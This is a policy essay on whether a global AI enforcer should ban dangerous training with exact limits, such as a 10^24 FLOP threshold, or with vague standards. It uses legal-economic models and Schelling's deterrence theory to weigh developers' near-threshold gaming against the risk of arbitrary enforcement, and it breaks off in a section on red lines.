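# Exact or vague prohibitions for a global AI enforcer: gaming below published limits and the risk of arbitrary enforcement

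## The choice between exact and vague prohibitions

A law or treaty that forbids something can fix the limit in advance or leave it to later judgment. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour fixes it in advance, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed leaves a court to decide afterward what speed was unreasonable. Drafters of international controls on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice. Some proposals would give one authority, called a *global enforcer* here, the power to stop a short list of dangerous AI activities anywhere in the world. Its prohibitions would have to be exact, vague, or a mixture of the two.

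No global AI enforcer exists. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI in August 2025. Their task is to assess evidence and build agreement among countries, not to prohibit anything (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). In a speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, President Donald Trump had rejected the idea of any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The same month, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that states start with bans every country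 could support, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

Every ban on the list would need a test for breach, a way to tell whether a particular project had broken it. Inspectors need the test to know what to look for, and developers need it to know what to avoid. A ban on "dangerous AI" is of little use to either until someone says how to recognise dangerous AI.

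### One ban in two wordings

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that contains both exact and vague tests. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it describes as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. One article prohibits training an AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP.

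A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal values, usually using very large amounts of data, and *training compute* is the total number of operations this takes. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs just under 10^15 operations per second in a common number format, so at full speed it would need about 32 years to reach the limit. A thousand of them would need about twelve days. DeepSeek-V3, a model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would have been illegal.

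The draft's opening article instead commits governments not to allow "activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Later articles give this phrase much of its content, but read alone, as if it were the whole prohibition, it is a good example of a vague rule to contrast with the numerical limit.

Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP with a new training method. Under a numerical ban, its engineers can calculate that the run is below the limit and go ahead. If the ban is vague, they have to guess how the enforcer will judge the method, perhaps months after they have used it.

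Louis Kaplow, who works on the economics of law at Harvard, distinguishes rules from standards solely by when their content is decided. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), the lawmaker decides the content of a *rule* before anyone acts, while whoever judges the act decides the content of a *standard* afterwards. In Kaplow's example, a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide later which substances count. Similarly, the 55 mph limit is a rule and the ban on unreasonable speed is a standard. Lawmakers have practical reasons to use both, since *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) argues that rules generally cost more to write and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

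Exact and vague prohibitions differ in degree. Kaplow treats a standard as essentially a rule, whatever its wording, if everyone knows that the judge will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. Similarly, "materially advance toward superintelligence" would become rule-like if the enforcer were known to decide every case by a published set of capability tests. Precedent has a similar effect, because developers learn a little more from each decided case about where the limit lies.

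A *bright line* is a rule exact enough that anyone can tell which side of it an act falls on. Even a limit of 10^24 FLOP needs counting conventions to meet this standard, because chips can calculate in number formats of different precision and a developer may train a model in several stages. Scher and colleagues therefore have to specify how to convert operations between formats and state that later fine-tuning of a finished model also counts as a training run. Without such conventions, two honest engineers could count the same project and disagree about whether it exceeds the limit.

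### Proxies, and how well a ban fits its purpose

The number of operations is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the danger it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they would rather limit what a trained system can do. But no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before its training, and compute is comparatively easy to define and measure. Regulators elsewhere use proxies for similar reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outside auditors could check AI companies, notes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for the companies concerned.

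An exact rule's wording can fail to match its purpose. A rule is *over-inclusive* where it forbids harmless acts and *under-inclusive* where it allows harmful ones. A 55 mph limit forbids driving at 60 on an empty road in clear weather and allows 54 in thick fog. A limit of 10^24 FLOP without exemptions would forbid a very large training run for self-driving cars, which is why the draft lets its technical body exempt such work. The limit would also allow anything dangerous built with less compute.

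That second gap widens with time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. At those rates, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 with a legal 10^24 FLOP after one year at the slow end, or after little more than three months at the fast end. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, concludes that a training limit is effective only if advanced models still need large, monitored clusters of chips and models trained below the limit stay harmless. Some models also give better answers when they run for longer, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI models in use, every existing compute threshold attaches its duties only to training.

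The vague wording avoids these faults on paper, because "activities that materially advance toward superintelligence" describes exactly what the ban is meant to stop. How well it fits in practice depends on the people who apply it, and Kaplow warns against assuming that a judge with an open-ended question will weigh every relevant fact. Tax codes and safety regulations are often far more detailed and sensitive to context than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax or precaution was appropriate. Scher and colleagues turned to a proxy because it is hard to tell before training how capable a model will be. If nobody can tell, an enforcer with a vague mandate can't either, and has to guess or wait until the model is trained.

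### Exactness, publication and response

Arguments about exact and vague prohibitions tend to conflate three decisions that an enforcer could make separately: how exact to make the test, whether to publish it, and how predictably to respond when someone fails it.

A test can be exact and secret. If the enforcer writes a limit of 10^24 FLOP into its inspectors' manual and tells nobody else, the laboratory planning its run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP is no better off than under the vague phrase. Kaplow's definition depends on the content that people understand in advance, so the hidden number works like a standard for the laboratory. It works like a rule for the inspectors, because the manual limits what they can decide, at least if somebody can check their decisions against it afterwards.

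A published test can also be vague. A current example is the US bill that lawmakers unveiled on 23 September 2026, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines what is banned partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This wording does not specify how many domains make a broad range, which humans are the standard of comparison, or what counts as an easy modification, and the penalty for an individual is up to 20 years in prison.

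Even when a prohibition sets an exact, public limit, the enforcer may act at a different one. A contributor to the National Academies' *Managing Speed*, a review of American speed limits, recalled a road where the posted limit had stayed at 55 mph while the limit that drivers believed the police enforced had risen to 65, and the contributor's own speed had risen with it. Conversely, an enforcer could attach an automatic penalty, such as a ban on buying AI chips, to a finding of breach that nobody could have foreseen.

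A finding that drivers, taxpayers or governments behave differently when they are unsure may concern uncertainty about the limit or about the penalty. An enforcer can leave either one uncertain while making the other clear, so evidence about one kind of uncertainty may not apply to the other.

### Gaming below the limit and arbitrary enforcement

The risk of an exact limit is that people can see how much they can get away with. *Near-threshold gaming* means deliberately staying just inside a published limit while still achieving most of what it was meant to prevent. *Beyond Training* lists four known ways to do this under a compute limit, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model after its first training, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. Each could produce near-frontier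 abilities while keeping total training compute under the threshold. Kaplow makes the general point about tax evasion, where setting out the law in more detail in advance may simply help people get round it.

*Salami tactics* are a related problem, in which someone advances in steps that are each too small to be worth punishing. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a government might let a national laboratory train at 1.05 × 10^24 and then, if no one reacted, at 1.2 × 10^24. Few states would risk a confrontation with a great power over an excess of five per cent. An exact limit makes the excess obvious, but it does not make states willing to act on it.

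A vague prohibition risks letting the enforcer make the law as it goes along. If the test is whether an activity materially advances toward superintelligence, the enforcer could find a breach in one country's laboratory and none in another's that did much the same work, and neither laboratory could point to a figure that proves the decision wrong. Even when the enforcer acts in good faith, developers who cannot tell where the limit lies may abandon lawful and useful research to stay well clear of it, a reaction known as *overcompliance*. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk" even though it sets numerical limits, but they think the present course carries more risk.

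A developer accused of exceeding an exact limit of 10^24 FLOP can produce the logs and dispute the count. A vague ban is harder to dispute in this way, but it can cover a dangerous technique that nobody had thought of when the treaty was signed. How serious gaming and arbitrary enforcement would be in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may well be different for AI than for roads or taxes.

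### What is unusual about a global AI enforcer

Most thinking about rules and standards concerns laws that govern large numbers of ordinary people, such as speed limits, which have to be simple because millions of drivers must understand them. The subjects of a global ban on advanced AI training would be few, expert and rich. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict, and Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres. These subjects could follow a complicated rule, but they would also have the skill and money to search it for gaps. An enforcer could know most of them by name, which makes case-by-case judgment more feasible than it would be for traffic.

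The harm may also be irreversible. Barnett classes both the development and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, because anyone who holds a trained model can copy the file, and other states could hardly verify that every copy was gone. Barnett's institute favours a halt, and the judgment depends on how dangerous such models turn out to be. If Barnett is right, this counts against any standard that the enforcer applies only after the event, when a finding of breach would come too late, and equally against a numerical limit set too high. The enforcer could instead require permission before training begins. Kaplow points out that the difference between rules and standards may disappear where officials decide on future conduct, as in granting a licence, because the applicant gets a definite answer before acting either way. The applicant would still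 depend on the official's discretion.

National courts can restrain a vague law by striking down bad readings of it and binding later judges to good ones. A global enforcer would have no higher court above it. Under the draft treaty, the senior organ is an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, and each can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system. In an emergency, the head of that body could also change even the exact compute thresholds immediately, and the change could stand for thirty days without the Council's approval. The draft commits its parties to a process for resolving disputes, but the two states with vetoes would also have the most at stake in how "materially advance" is read.

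## Economic models of exact and uncertain limits

The simplest economic comparison of exact laws (rules) and vague laws (standards) considers the cost of writing and using them. A lawmaker pays the extra cost of writing a rule only once, while people pay the extra cost of interpreting a standard every time they use it. Kaplow therefore argues that the choice depends on how often people will use the law. If a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard, and each use of the standard costs $50,000 more in legal advice and hearings, the rule is cheaper after more than 200 uses.

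Kaplow counts the people who consult a law before acting as well as the judges who apply it afterwards. A rule may therefore suit catastrophic acts, even though they ought to be rare, which seems to favour a standard. A ban on dangerous training runs might never lead to a conviction and still guide hundreds of decisions a year about runs near the limit. Drafting costs are also trivial next to a disaster. For irreversible harm, Kaplow's more important point is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out what it requires at little expense.

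For a new technology, the main difficulty may be that nobody yet knows what a good rule would contain. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) take this view of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend that governments start mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, closely supervise how developers interpret them, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Their advice rests on seven stated assumptions, and they accept that anyone who rejects these might prefer more rules. One assumption is that officials can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed requirements. This requires access to the company, which a state could deny to a global enforcer. Another is that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. Large companies can afford the lawyers, but it is unclear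 whether they would respond by doing too much or too little.

### Overcompliance and undercompliance

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out how a profit-seeking actor responds to a limit whose position it does not know. Their illustration is a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. By running more trains or buying fewer spark guards, the railway makes more money and starts more fires. Call the level of this risky activity x. The railway's benefit is B(x), and the expected harm to others is L(x). F(x) is the probability that a court will judge x illegal, in which case the railway pays for all of the harm. Its expected gain is

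B(x) − F(x)L(x).

Society does best at the level x*, where a little more activity would benefit the railway exactly as much as it would harm the neighbours. If a prime marks a rate of change, this means that B′(x*) = L′(x*). Differentiating the railway's expected gain and substituting this equality gives its incentive at x*:

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

The railway gains by going beyond x* (undercomplying) when the expression is positive, and stops short of x* (overcomplying) when it is negative. The first term reflects the chance of escaping judgment, since the railway ignores the share of the extra harm it does not expect to pay for. The second term reflects how each extra unit of activity raises the chance of having to pay for all the harm, including harm that a perfectly law-abiding railway would have caused.

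Suppose an actor who chooses x gains a benefit of B(x) = 10x − x²/2 and causes harm of L(x) = x²/2. With no law, the actor would choose x = 10. Marginal benefit is 10 − x and marginal harm is x, so the best level for society is 5, where the benefit of 37.5 exceeds the harm of 12.5 by 25. If the law sets a known limit at 5, the actor chooses exactly 5, because going any further would make it pay for harm of at least 12.5, which would exceed the extra profit.

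Now suppose the actor knows only that the court will place the limit somewhere between 4 and 6, with every position equally likely. At x = 5 the chance of a finding of breach is one half, and it rises by one half for each further unit. The incentive is therefore 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 12.5, or −3.75, so the actor reduces x. Its expected gain is highest where 10 + x − 3x²/4 = 0, at about 4.38. If the range is instead 1 to 9, the chance of breach at 5 is still one half, but it rises by only one eighth per unit. The incentive becomes 2.5 − 1.56, which is positive, so the actor increases x to about 5.33.

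In both cases the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient, and its average limit is exactly right, but the uncertainty still changes behaviour. When the uncertainty is narrow, the actor overcomplies because a small retreat greatly reduces the risk. In this example, uncertainty of ±0.5 makes the actor retreat to 4.5, the lowest limit the court could apply. When the uncertainty is wide, the same retreat reduces the risk only slightly, and the chance of going unpunished has more influence on the actor. The two effects cancel at ±2.5.

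The cautious response depends on a sudden jump in the penalty. Calfee and Craswell compare full damages with a rule under which an offender pays only for harm beyond what the legal limit would have allowed. Under that rule, an offender who slightly exceeds the limit pays almost nothing, so the second term disappears and uncertainty can only lead to undercompliance. With a limit of 5 ± 1, the actor in the example would choose about 5.58 instead of 4.38.

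### Severe penalties

Many laws punish a breach with a fixed penalty that does not depend on the harm. If the fine is K, the actor's expected gain is B(x) − K·F(x), and Calfee and Craswell find that the right fine is

K* = L′(x*)/F′(x*).

With a limit of 5 ± 4, this fine is 5 divided by one eighth, or 40, and the actor chooses 5. If the fine is 60, the actor cuts back to 2.5. At 72 or more, it cuts back to 1, the highest level certain to be safe, and society loses 16 of the 25 units of net benefit the activity could have produced. But under a known limit, the actor stays at 5 whether the fine is 40, 72 or 7,200, provided that the enforcer measures accurately. So a penalty severe enough to make an exact ban credible can deter too much useful activity when the ban is vague. A permanent ban on buying AI chips, for example, would work much like a very large fixed fine, because it would be no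 lighter for a slight breach.

Raising penalties to make up for offenders who escape can also cause overcompliance. Economists of crime traditionally recommend dividing the harm by the probability of punishment, so that an offender with a one-in-two chance of escape pays double. Calfee and Craswell show that this makes the penalty too high when acting more cautiously also lowers the chance of punishment. In the example with ±4, doubling full damages would move the actor from 5.33 to about 4.26, and the correct multiplier is only 1.23. With ±1, the correct multiplier is 0.57, so the court should charge less than the harm. Risk aversion increases overcompliance further, since a risk-averse actor will give up more profit to reduce the chance of liability.

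Irreversible harm complicates this in three ways. First, whether a penalty is severe depends on the harm at stake. If one more unit of activity does twenty times as much damage, the right fixed fine is also twenty times as large, so a penalty that looks very severe may only be adequate.

Second, the actor may be unable to pay. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, note that a bank that caused a massive financial failure would have nothing left to pay damages with. In the numerical example, an actor that could lose at most 12.5 would have no reason to obey even a known limit at 5, since going on to 10 would earn it another 12.5. No wording of the limit solves this problem, so an enforcer facing such an actor has to be able to stop the activity itself.

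The third complication arises when a ban aims to bring a risk almost to zero. Calfee and Craswell show that undercompliance is most likely in this case if the penalty is full damages. When the permitted risk is tiny, the expected damages at that level are tiny too, so the actor gains little from extra caution. A fixed penalty avoids this problem because it stays large however small the risk, but it also brings back the danger of overcompliance.

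The harm from overcompliance depends on what people give up. In the example, society loses the same amount whether the actor stops at 4.67 or goes to 5.33. If a catastrophe began at 5.2, going to 5.33 would be far worse, and an enforcer might accept some lost research for a margin of safety. An exact limit set at 4.5 could also provide that margin.

### When sitting at the limit does harm

In the model, the law intends people to go right up to a known limit, although those who do are often suspected of exploiting it. If the best level is 5 and the limit is set there, an actor that stops at exactly 5 has done nothing wrong, even if many others do the same. However, the model assumes that the law limits the quantity that causes the harm. This is not true of a proxy such as training compute, because a developer may be able to build something dangerous with less compute.

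Suppose that the limit of 5 applies only to activity that inspectors can count, and that the actor can add uncounted activity of the same kind at an extra cost of 3 per unit. The actor will do 5 counted units and 2 uncounted ones, because beyond a total of 7 the additional benefit per unit falls below 3. The actor has obeyed the law as written, but the harm has almost doubled, from 12.5 to 24.5. The table compares this outcome with the earlier ones. Net value is the benefit minus the harm and any cost of evasion.

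| Limit | Penalty | Total activity | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, at 5 | Full damages | 5.00 | 25.0 |
| Uncertain, 5 ± 1 | Full damages | 4.38 | 24.6 |
| Uncertain, 5 ± 4 | Full damages | 5.33 | 24.9 |
| Uncertain, 5 ± 4 | Fixed fine of 60 | 2.50 | 18.8 |
| Uncertain, 5 ± 4 | Fixed fine of 72 or more | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| Known, at 5, but evadable | Full damages | 7.00 | 15.0 |

The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between them is informative. Vagueness causes very little loss when the penalty matches the harm, far less than an easily evaded proxy does. When the penalty is fixed and severe, vagueness can cause more loss than the evasion it prevents. The comparison is also biased toward the vague law because it assumes that the judge can see the total activity, including the part that inspectors could not count. If the judge has no better evidence than the inspectors,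 a developer can evade the vague law in much the same way as the proxy.

### Uncertainty as a filter

Calfee and Craswell assume that every actor has the same costs and benefits. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, drops that assumption and reaches a more favourable view of uncertainty. The guiding example is a European Union competition rule that forbids certain restrictive agreements between firms, such as exclusive dealing, but exempts them if the firms' market shares are below 30 per cent. The firms know this figure and their own shares, but they cannot be sure how the European Commission will define the market or measure the sales.

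Suppose a firm with a 25 per cent share would gain little from such an agreement, while another with 35 per cent would gain a great deal. If the Commission measured shares perfectly, the first firm would go ahead and the second would not, though society might prefer the opposite. If the Commission sometimes makes errors, the first firm risks punishment and decides that the agreement is not worth it, while the second has some chance of escaping punishment and goes ahead. The uncertainty makes each firm act partly on its private knowledge of what it stands to gain, which the Commission never learns.

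In Lang's numerical illustration, harm averages 200, private benefits range evenly from 0 to 600, and the penalty is 600. When the enforcer gives private benefits full weight, the best certain limit is a harm of 300, which lets every firm below it act and stops every firm above it. If the enforcer's reading can be wrong by up to 300 in either direction, a firm doing harm of 200 has a one-in-three chance of paying 600, for an expected penalty of 200. A firm doing harm of 400 has a two-in-three chance, for an expected penalty of 400. The uncertain limit therefore works much like a tax equal to the harm, and Lang calculates that welfare rises by 30 per cent.

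This gain depends on how fast harm grows. Lang proves that uncertainty helps only if it is not too large. In a simple case, the result is certain to hold for uncertainty up to (π − κ)/2γ, where π is the penalty, κ is the cost of imposing it, and γ is the rate at which harm grows. With a penalty of 600, no cost of imposing it and γ = 1, this maximum is ±300, as in the illustration. It falls to ±30 if harm grows ten times as fast, and to ±3 if harm grows a hundred times as fast. For an activity that turns from useful to catastrophic over a short distance, the result therefore guarantees a benefit only from very small amounts of uncertainty.

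Half of Lang's benefit also comes from acts above the limit that go ahead because someone values them highly. That may be desirable for an exclusive-dealing agreement, but in a race to build superintelligence, the laboratory with the most to gain privately may be the one that an enforcer most needs to stop, and its private gain is a poor guide to what everyone else would want. Lang does not recommend deliberately vague laws, and acknowledges that uncertainty may make an enforcer less accountable, and corruption and capture by the regulated industry harder to prevent. The uncertainty in the EU example comes from measurement, not vague wording. An exact limit of 10^24 FLOP would be similarly uncertain in practice if inspectors had to estimate the size of a training run from a data centre's electricity use.

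Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, extend the argument to negligence law, under which people who cause an accident pay for it only if they took less than reasonable care. If everyone knows exactly how much care the law requires, people with different costs of taking care all take that amount. When courts make random errors, levels of care differ again, and people with lower costs take more.

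They also describe a second effect: people who don't know what "reasonable" means infer it partly from their own situation. Someone who finds precautions easy assumes that most others do too and expects a demanding standard, while someone who finds them hard expects a lenient one. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci regard this as useful, since people who find precautions harder ought to take somewhat less care. The same inference looks dangerous when a single failure could be irreversible. A laboratory that was short of money or behind its rivals would find safety testing expensive and would be inclined to believe that the law required little of it, even though the cost of testing hardly affects how much society would want from that laboratory.

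### Hiding what will be checked

Another reason to leave people uncertain is that they may neglect whatever the enforcer does not reward or inspect. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, discuss the *U.S. News* rankings of American law schools, which used a known formula and weights. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. Unseen examinations are an old remedy for such neglect, and Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part would be tested.

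In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer wants reasonable effort on both. If the rewards are known and proportional to measured performance, at least one kind of worker will neglect a task entirely, even when the employer offers a choice of contracts. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random, after the work is done, between two payment formulas that favour different tasks. A worker who dislikes risk then puts effort into both tasks to reduce the risk of low pay.

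A worker who dislikes risk has to be paid more to accept a random scheme. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme beats the random one if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker is not averse enough to risk, or if the employer does not care enough about balance between the tasks. They also show that the random scheme can beat every transparent one, for instance when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately.

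Suppose that an AI developer has to show both that its model won't help anyone make biological weapons and that it won't break into computer systems. The developer knows which of these is easier to fix, and excellent work on one doesn't make up for failure on the other. Both facts favour hiding which tests an inspector will emphasise. The condition that the developer is cautious about risk is less certain to hold. A company with shareholders may well be cautious, but a government that fears a rival's lead may prefer to gamble, and ambiguity between states raises further problems. The tests would also have to happen before release, whereas the worker in the model is paid after the results are in.

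Hiding where inspectors will check can fail when there are few of them. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses police patrols as a metaphor for school examinations, and finds that the best policy depends on the costs of learning and of monitoring. For pupils who find learning costly, the school should announce exactly what the test will cover. Suppose, for example, police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and the fine for speeding is $200. If they hide, a driver faces an expected fine of $20 per mile. Drivers who would gain $15 a mile from speeding slow down everywhere, while drivers who would gain $30 speed everywhere. For the second group, the police do better to announce where they are, because those drivers will at least slow down on the 10 watched miles.

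The police can also announce roughly where the patrols are. If they said that all ten were within a particular 66-mile stretch, a driver there would face a 15 per cent chance of a fine, just enough to outweigh a gain of $30. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) similarly shows that police may minimise crime by concentrating their effort in irregular periods of intense surveillance.

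These policies concern inspection, and speeding is illegal on all 100 miles whatever the police announce. An enforcer could therefore publish an exact prohibition and keep its inspection plans secret. However, Lazear's advice changes because the harm is irreversible. Making ten miles safe helps when each mile has its own accidents. If one reckless driver anywhere could destroy the whole road, protecting a tenth of it would help very little, and the enforcer would need enough inspectors, or a large enough penalty, to deter people everywhere.

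### A few powerful actors and permission in advance

Officials who settle a standard after seeing what people do can learn from what they see. Kotowski and colleagues model a regulator that does not know what it would cost banks to hold more capital as protection against losses. If it tells banks only to take due care, it can learn something about their costs from their first choices and then set a better requirement. This works best when there are many banks and none is large enough to influence the result.

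A single large bank will behave differently. It can deliberately start with little capital, expecting that the regulator will not force an expensive correction later. The regulator may then prefer a rule, because the bank gains nothing from this tactic if the requirement is fixed in advance. Kotowski and colleagues add that even manipulated behaviour can provide useful information, and that a standard is sometimes still worthwhile.

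The leading AI developers resemble the single bank more than the crowd. Under a vague ban, one of them could build a vast data centre or begin a controversial project, then argue that stopping it would waste billions of dollars. An enforcer wanting to avoid a confrontation would be tempted to interpret the ban leniently. But Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator can enforce its rule perfectly and that nobody can get round it, so their case for rules leaves out the gaming that makes rules risky for AI.

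If the enforcer required permission before projects start instead of judging them once finished, uncertainty would affect developers differently. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find that firms usually lose from a less certain law if enforcers concentrate on the worst offenders, or if penalties rise with the size of the breach. An unexpectedly strict reading makes a firm's breach look worse and costs it more, but the firm gets no reward for having been too careful if the reading is unexpectedly lenient. This helps to explain why large companies sometimes accept a less favourable rule if it is clear.

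The result reverses when a firm needs approval from a cautious regulator. Suppose a livestock farm offers to capture 60 per cent of its waste, and the regulator approves only plans that exceed the legal requirement by at least 20 percentage points. If the requirement is known to be 50 per cent, the regulator will refuse the plan. If the regulator is equally likely to set the requirement anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, the farm has a 37.5 per cent chance of approval, because it succeeds at any figure of 40 or lower. Every figure above 40 leads to the same refusal, so the farm gains from the lenient possibilities and loses nothing from the strict ones.

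Baker and Raskolnikov study the firms' interests and do not ask whether society gains. The same asymmetry is a concern when harm is irreversible, because approved projects are disproportionately those for which the regulator happened to read the law leniently. If those readings were mistakes, the regulator would approve too many dangerous projects. A global enforcer that licensed training runs under a vague safety test would need a wider margin of caution to compensate, which it would also have to apply to harmless projects.

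## Deterrence theory: small steps and deliberate ambiguity

The economic models mostly assume that an enforcer will punish the breaches it finds. But states often leave breaches unpunished, because sanctions, sabotage or war may harm them more than the breach did. Deterrence theory, which grew largely out of Cold War strategy, studies when an enforcer can credibly threaten a punishment that would also harm itself.

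### Steps too small to punish

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling explains salami tactics with a child whose parents forbid it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in the water, then stands up, then wades without going any deeper. Next it goes slightly deeper, arguing that the depth averages out because the child moves back and forth. Soon the parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight.

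Suppose punishing someone does 5 units of harm to the enforcer, and each forbidden step does 1 unit of harm. An enforcer that considers only the latest step will never accept 5 units of harm to prevent 1. After ten steps, the total harm is 10 units, twice the harm of one punishment.

An enforcer that looks ahead may do better. Suppose punishment blocks the current step and ends the advance for good, but cannot undo earlier steps. Suppose also that the challenger, if left alone, will take either all the remaining steps or none. At the first step, punishment is worthwhile if the enforcer thinks the other nine are more than 44 per cent likely to follow, because 1 + 9 × 0.44 is about 5. By the fifth step, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. From the sixth step on, no more than 5 of harm remains to be prevented, so punishment can't leave the enforcer better off. The enforcer therefore has to act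 early, when it has the least evidence of what the challenger intends.

If punishment could also undo past steps, the enforcer could safely wait until the sixth step, when it would give up 5 to recover 6. But punishment could not undo the spread of a dangerous AI model that people have already copied.

*Salami Tactics* (2021) models one state's decision to seize something and its rival's decision to accept the loss or retaliate. The rival accepts the loss when the harm it would suffer from retaliating outweighs the present and future influence it expects to save. Salami tactics are therefore most attractive when retaliation would be damaging, reversal is unlikely, each advance requires few resources, the rival does not fear further advances, and further gains are possible. Training slightly beyond an agreed limit could meet most of these conditions. A developer could also calm fears about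 its next step by calling the excess a counting error, much as a government may say that a patrol crossed a border by mistake. Schelling describes this kind of probing, in which an intruder who meets no objection continues and treats the first incident as a precedent.

Delay can also make punishment harder. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, the territory a state holds today determines its odds of winning a war later, and the outcome resembles salami tactics, in which a state makes large gains through a series of small ones. The same would be true of AI if each improved model helped its owner build the next one or withstand retaliation.

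### Conspicuous lines

An enforcer can make its threat believable by choosing one step and treating it as a breach of the whole commitment. Suppose everyone expects that if the enforcer tolerates the fourth step, it will tolerate the rest. It would then lose 7 instead of 1 by letting the fourth step pass, so it would rather punish and lose 5. A challenger who knows this stops after three steps. But the challenger also knows that the first three will go unpunished, so the enforcer has to accept their combined harm of 3. The enforcer could prevent all the harm by treating the first step as the breach, but it would then also forbid any harmless activity that looks the same.

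This works only if both sides see the chosen step as different from those around it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) gives the example of a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent of something. The negotiator can retreat to 50 and hold firm there, but at 49 the other side will expect the retreat to continue. For similar reasons, Schelling thinks the opposing sides in the Second World War could settle on using no poison gas, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. "No nuclear weapons" is likewise a simpler limit than any particular size of bomb. Such a limit may also be hard to restore once broken, since Schelling expected that the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war would largely destroy the shared expectation that countries would not use them.

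The argument favours AI limits that mark a difference in kind. Nothing special happens at 10^24 FLOP, and if a great power trained at 1.2 × 10^24 without punishment, there would be no obvious higher number at which to start enforcing the limit. A ban on large training runs outside inspected data centres may be easier to defend. However, Schelling was mainly explaining limits that enemies reach without discussing them. Treaty negotiators can agree on a number openly, and Schelling notes that round numbers and precedents attract people even in open negotiations. A number can therefore become conspicuous because every party signed a treaty containing it.

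Schelling also advises against waiting for harm to reach some critical amount when it comes from many small steps. A donor may be unwilling to end all foreign aid over a small misuse of funds, but it can make a small cut each time. In the numerical example, an enforcer that could divide its punishment into ten parts, each lowering its own payoff by 0.5, would gain by punishing every step. An enforcer could also punish preparation. Schelling suggests a modest penalty for each step a would-be dog-kicker takes towards the dog, and an AI enforcer might similarly penalise an unregistered data centre before any training began. Small penalties work only if they outweigh what the challenger gains from each step, and they come too late if a single step could be catastrophic.

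Exact wording also makes it harder for the enforcer to find an excuse not to punish a breach. After a breach, both sides would like to avoid a punishment that would hurt them both. If the limit is loosely defined, they can agree that nobody crossed it, and a challenger who foresees this has less to fear. Schelling's example is an American promise in 1950 to give larger aid allotments to Marshall Plan countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. Officials had not fixed the basic allotments and would have to use judgment in setting them, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a cut. This made the promise hard to believe.

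### Gaps in red lines

A *red line* is a limit that a state threatens to defend. Dan Altman argues in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) that crises between states are often contests over gaps in these lines. The challenger looks for a way to take what it wants without clearly crossing the line. Its opponent then faces a *fait accompli*, a change already made that it must accept or try to reverse.

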